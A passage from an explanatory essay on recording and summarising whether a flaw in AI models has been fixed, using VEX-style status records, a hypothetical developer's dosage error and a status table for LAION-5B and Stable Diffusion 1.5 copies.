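| Known descendants | The hospital firm's fine-tune; others unknown |
| Next review | 1 July, or when Larch releases version 1.1 |

The record needs several dates because a recently updated statement can be based on an old test. VEX requires the dates when a supplier first issued a statement and last changed it, but not the date of the test behind it. If Larch corrected a spelling mistake in its statement in December, the statement would look current even if nobody had tested the model since May.

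Evidence about a hosted model goes out of date fastest. If the review date passes without a new test, the model's status should return to "unknown". A downloaded file can't change, so "unrepaired" remains true of any file with that hash. "Corrected" is less certain, even for a file, because a better test may later find errors that the first one missed.

Filling in nine fields for every artifact would be a lot of work for a small developer. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats publishing even the simpler VEX statement as a business decision for most suppliers. But Larch could use one entry for several artifacts while they share the same status and evidence, and split the entry when one of them changes. Its engineers would also need most of the information anyway to plan the repair. The tests are the expensive part, but a developer that can't afford them can still publish the status as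 "unknown".

The list could also become very long. The dependency graph for Olmo 3 alone has 681 artifacts, so recording ten flaws for each would take 6,810 entries. VEX avoids this by allowing incomplete lists, in which a product's absence implies nothing about its status. Larch could reasonably list only what it has supplied and the derivatives it knows about, while the makers of derivatives keep their own records and link them to Larch's. A reader who doesn't find a model on the list may still assume it is safe. Writing "others unknown" under the known descendants makes this mistake less likely.

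### The record for LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows how much of such a record outsiders could fill in. The flaw in this table is training on suspected child sexual abuse images or supplying links to them.

| Artifact | Who controls it | Status | Evidence and its date | Copies and descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: original LAION-5B | LAION | Withdrawn | LAION took it down on 19 December 2023 | Number of copies unknown |
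| Dataset: Re-LAION-5B | LAION | Corrected for images that partner organisations had listed by July 2024 | 2,236 links removed; released 30 August 2024 | Unknown |
| Copies of the original list or its images | Each holder | Unknown | No count of holders who cleaned or deleted their copies | Unknown |
| Weights: Stable Diffusion 1.5, official files | Runway | Withdrawn | Runway removed them on 29 August 2024, giving a different reason | Over 6 million downloads in the month before |
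| Copies of those weights | Civitai, re-uploaders and private holders | Unrepaired | Identical weights, still on offer after the removal | Number unknown |
| Fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Their makers | Unrepaired | They keep the original model's training history | Hundreds on Civitai; total unknown |
| Other models trained on LAION-5B | Their makers | Unknown | No complete list | Unknown |
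| Papers that used LAION-5B | Authors, journals and conferences | Unknown | No count of the papers or of any notices on them | Unknown |

Only one of the eight rows is "corrected", and that status is conditional. Nearly all the evidence is from 2023 and 2024, so by December 2026 most rows are overdue for review. The most useful review would compare Re-LAION-5B with the current lists of known abuse images, because LAION could do this itself without waiting for thousands of other people to report on their copies.

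The rows for fine-tunes and copied weights depend on how the table defines the flaw. If the table instead defined the flaw as the ability to generate new abuse images, each fine-tune would be "unknown" until somebody tested it, except for the kind that Thorn reported offenders were already using. Some might stay unknown, because a tester who produced such an image could be breaking the law by having it.

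A record that listed the address of every site still offering the weights could help people who would misuse them. A public version can omit the addresses, while the sites themselves and child-protection organisations receive the full one. CSAF already supports this. The draft of version 2.1 requires every document to have a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common system for showing how widely recipients may share information.

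### Three verdicts from one record

People who want to know whether Larch has fixed its dosage error are unlikely to read nine fields for each artifact, so somebody has to combine the entries. The result depends on the rule they use. Suppose that by 1 September Larch has released a new chat model, and the hospital firm has tested its fine-tune and found the error. All the figures here are invented.

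| Artifact | Share of all dose questions | Share of answers that are wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model 2, the latest | 62% | 0.2% | Corrected |
| Chat model 1, behind the dose filter | 20% | 0.1% | Mitigated |
| Downloaded copies of reasoning model 1.0 | 8% | 40% | Unrepaired |
| The hospital firm's fine-tune | 7% | 40% | Unrepaired |
| The hobbyist's copy and others like it | 3% | Unknown | Unknown |

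Each of three simple rules gives a different answer:

- Latest version: the flaw is fixed, because chat model 2 no longer has it.
- Usage-weighted share: the flaw is fixed for 62% of use, or reduced or fixed for 82%.
- Worst case: the flaw is not fixed, because two of the artifacts are unrepaired.

The latest-version rule works for someone about to sign up for Larch's chat service, who will never use the old models. It is much too generous for judging the whole company, because Larch could pass by releasing one good model and ignoring everyone who still had an older one.

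The usage-weighted share depends on usage estimates for downloaded models, which are mostly guesswork because the makers can't see how often people run the models. If people used the downloaded copies of reasoning model 1.0 three times as much as Larch thought, and everything else stayed the same, the fixed share of use would fall from 62% to 53%. Anyone who publishes such a figure should give a range and explain where the usage data came from.

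Usage is also a poor guide to harm. Out of a million dose questions, chat model 1 would get 200 wrong, chat model 2 would get 1,240 wrong, the firm's fine-tune 28,000 and the downloaded copies 32,000. Excluding untested models, the two unrepaired artifacts account for 15% of use and about 98% of the wrong answers. A nurse using hospital software is also more likely to act on an answer than a curious member of the public using a chatbot.

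The worst-case rule protects people best when they don't know which version they have. A hospital choosing a product with an unnamed model inside should assume the flaw is present until the supplier proves otherwise. But under this rule, a flaw in released weights would nearly always count as "not fixed", because one forgotten copy on a laptop is enough to keep it that way. Larch would then get no credit for repairing the products that most people use.

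None of the three works as a general rule, so anyone who announces a verdict should say which rule they used. For a safety flaw, the most informative short summary probably gives the status of the most-used product and the most dangerous exception.

### A headline that names its scope

The public still needs a short answer, and most people will see only a headline. "Larch fixes dosage error" would be false for everyone using the hospital firm's software. A few more words make the scope clear: "Larch fixes dosage error in its chatbot, but hospital software still has it". A notice from Larch can also give the versions and date: "Corrected in chat model 2 since 1 July. Do not use reasoning model 1.0, or products built on it, for drug doses."

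Editors and readers may drop the second half. The first half would still be true, because "in its chatbot" limits the claim to a product that Larch has corrected. If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the warning, since people using the corrected chatbot don't need to do anything.

An answer about their own copy would help many users more than any headline. OSV.dev's *Properties of a High Quality OSV Record* calls for software records from which a program can work out whether a flaw affects a particular user, which version to move to, and whether to replace a product that nobody maintains. If the record included hashes, a hospital's computer could check its model files in the same way and show staff a one-line answer. It could recognise an exact copy of reasoning model 1.0 at once, but it would recognise the firm's fine-tune only if the firm had published a record too.
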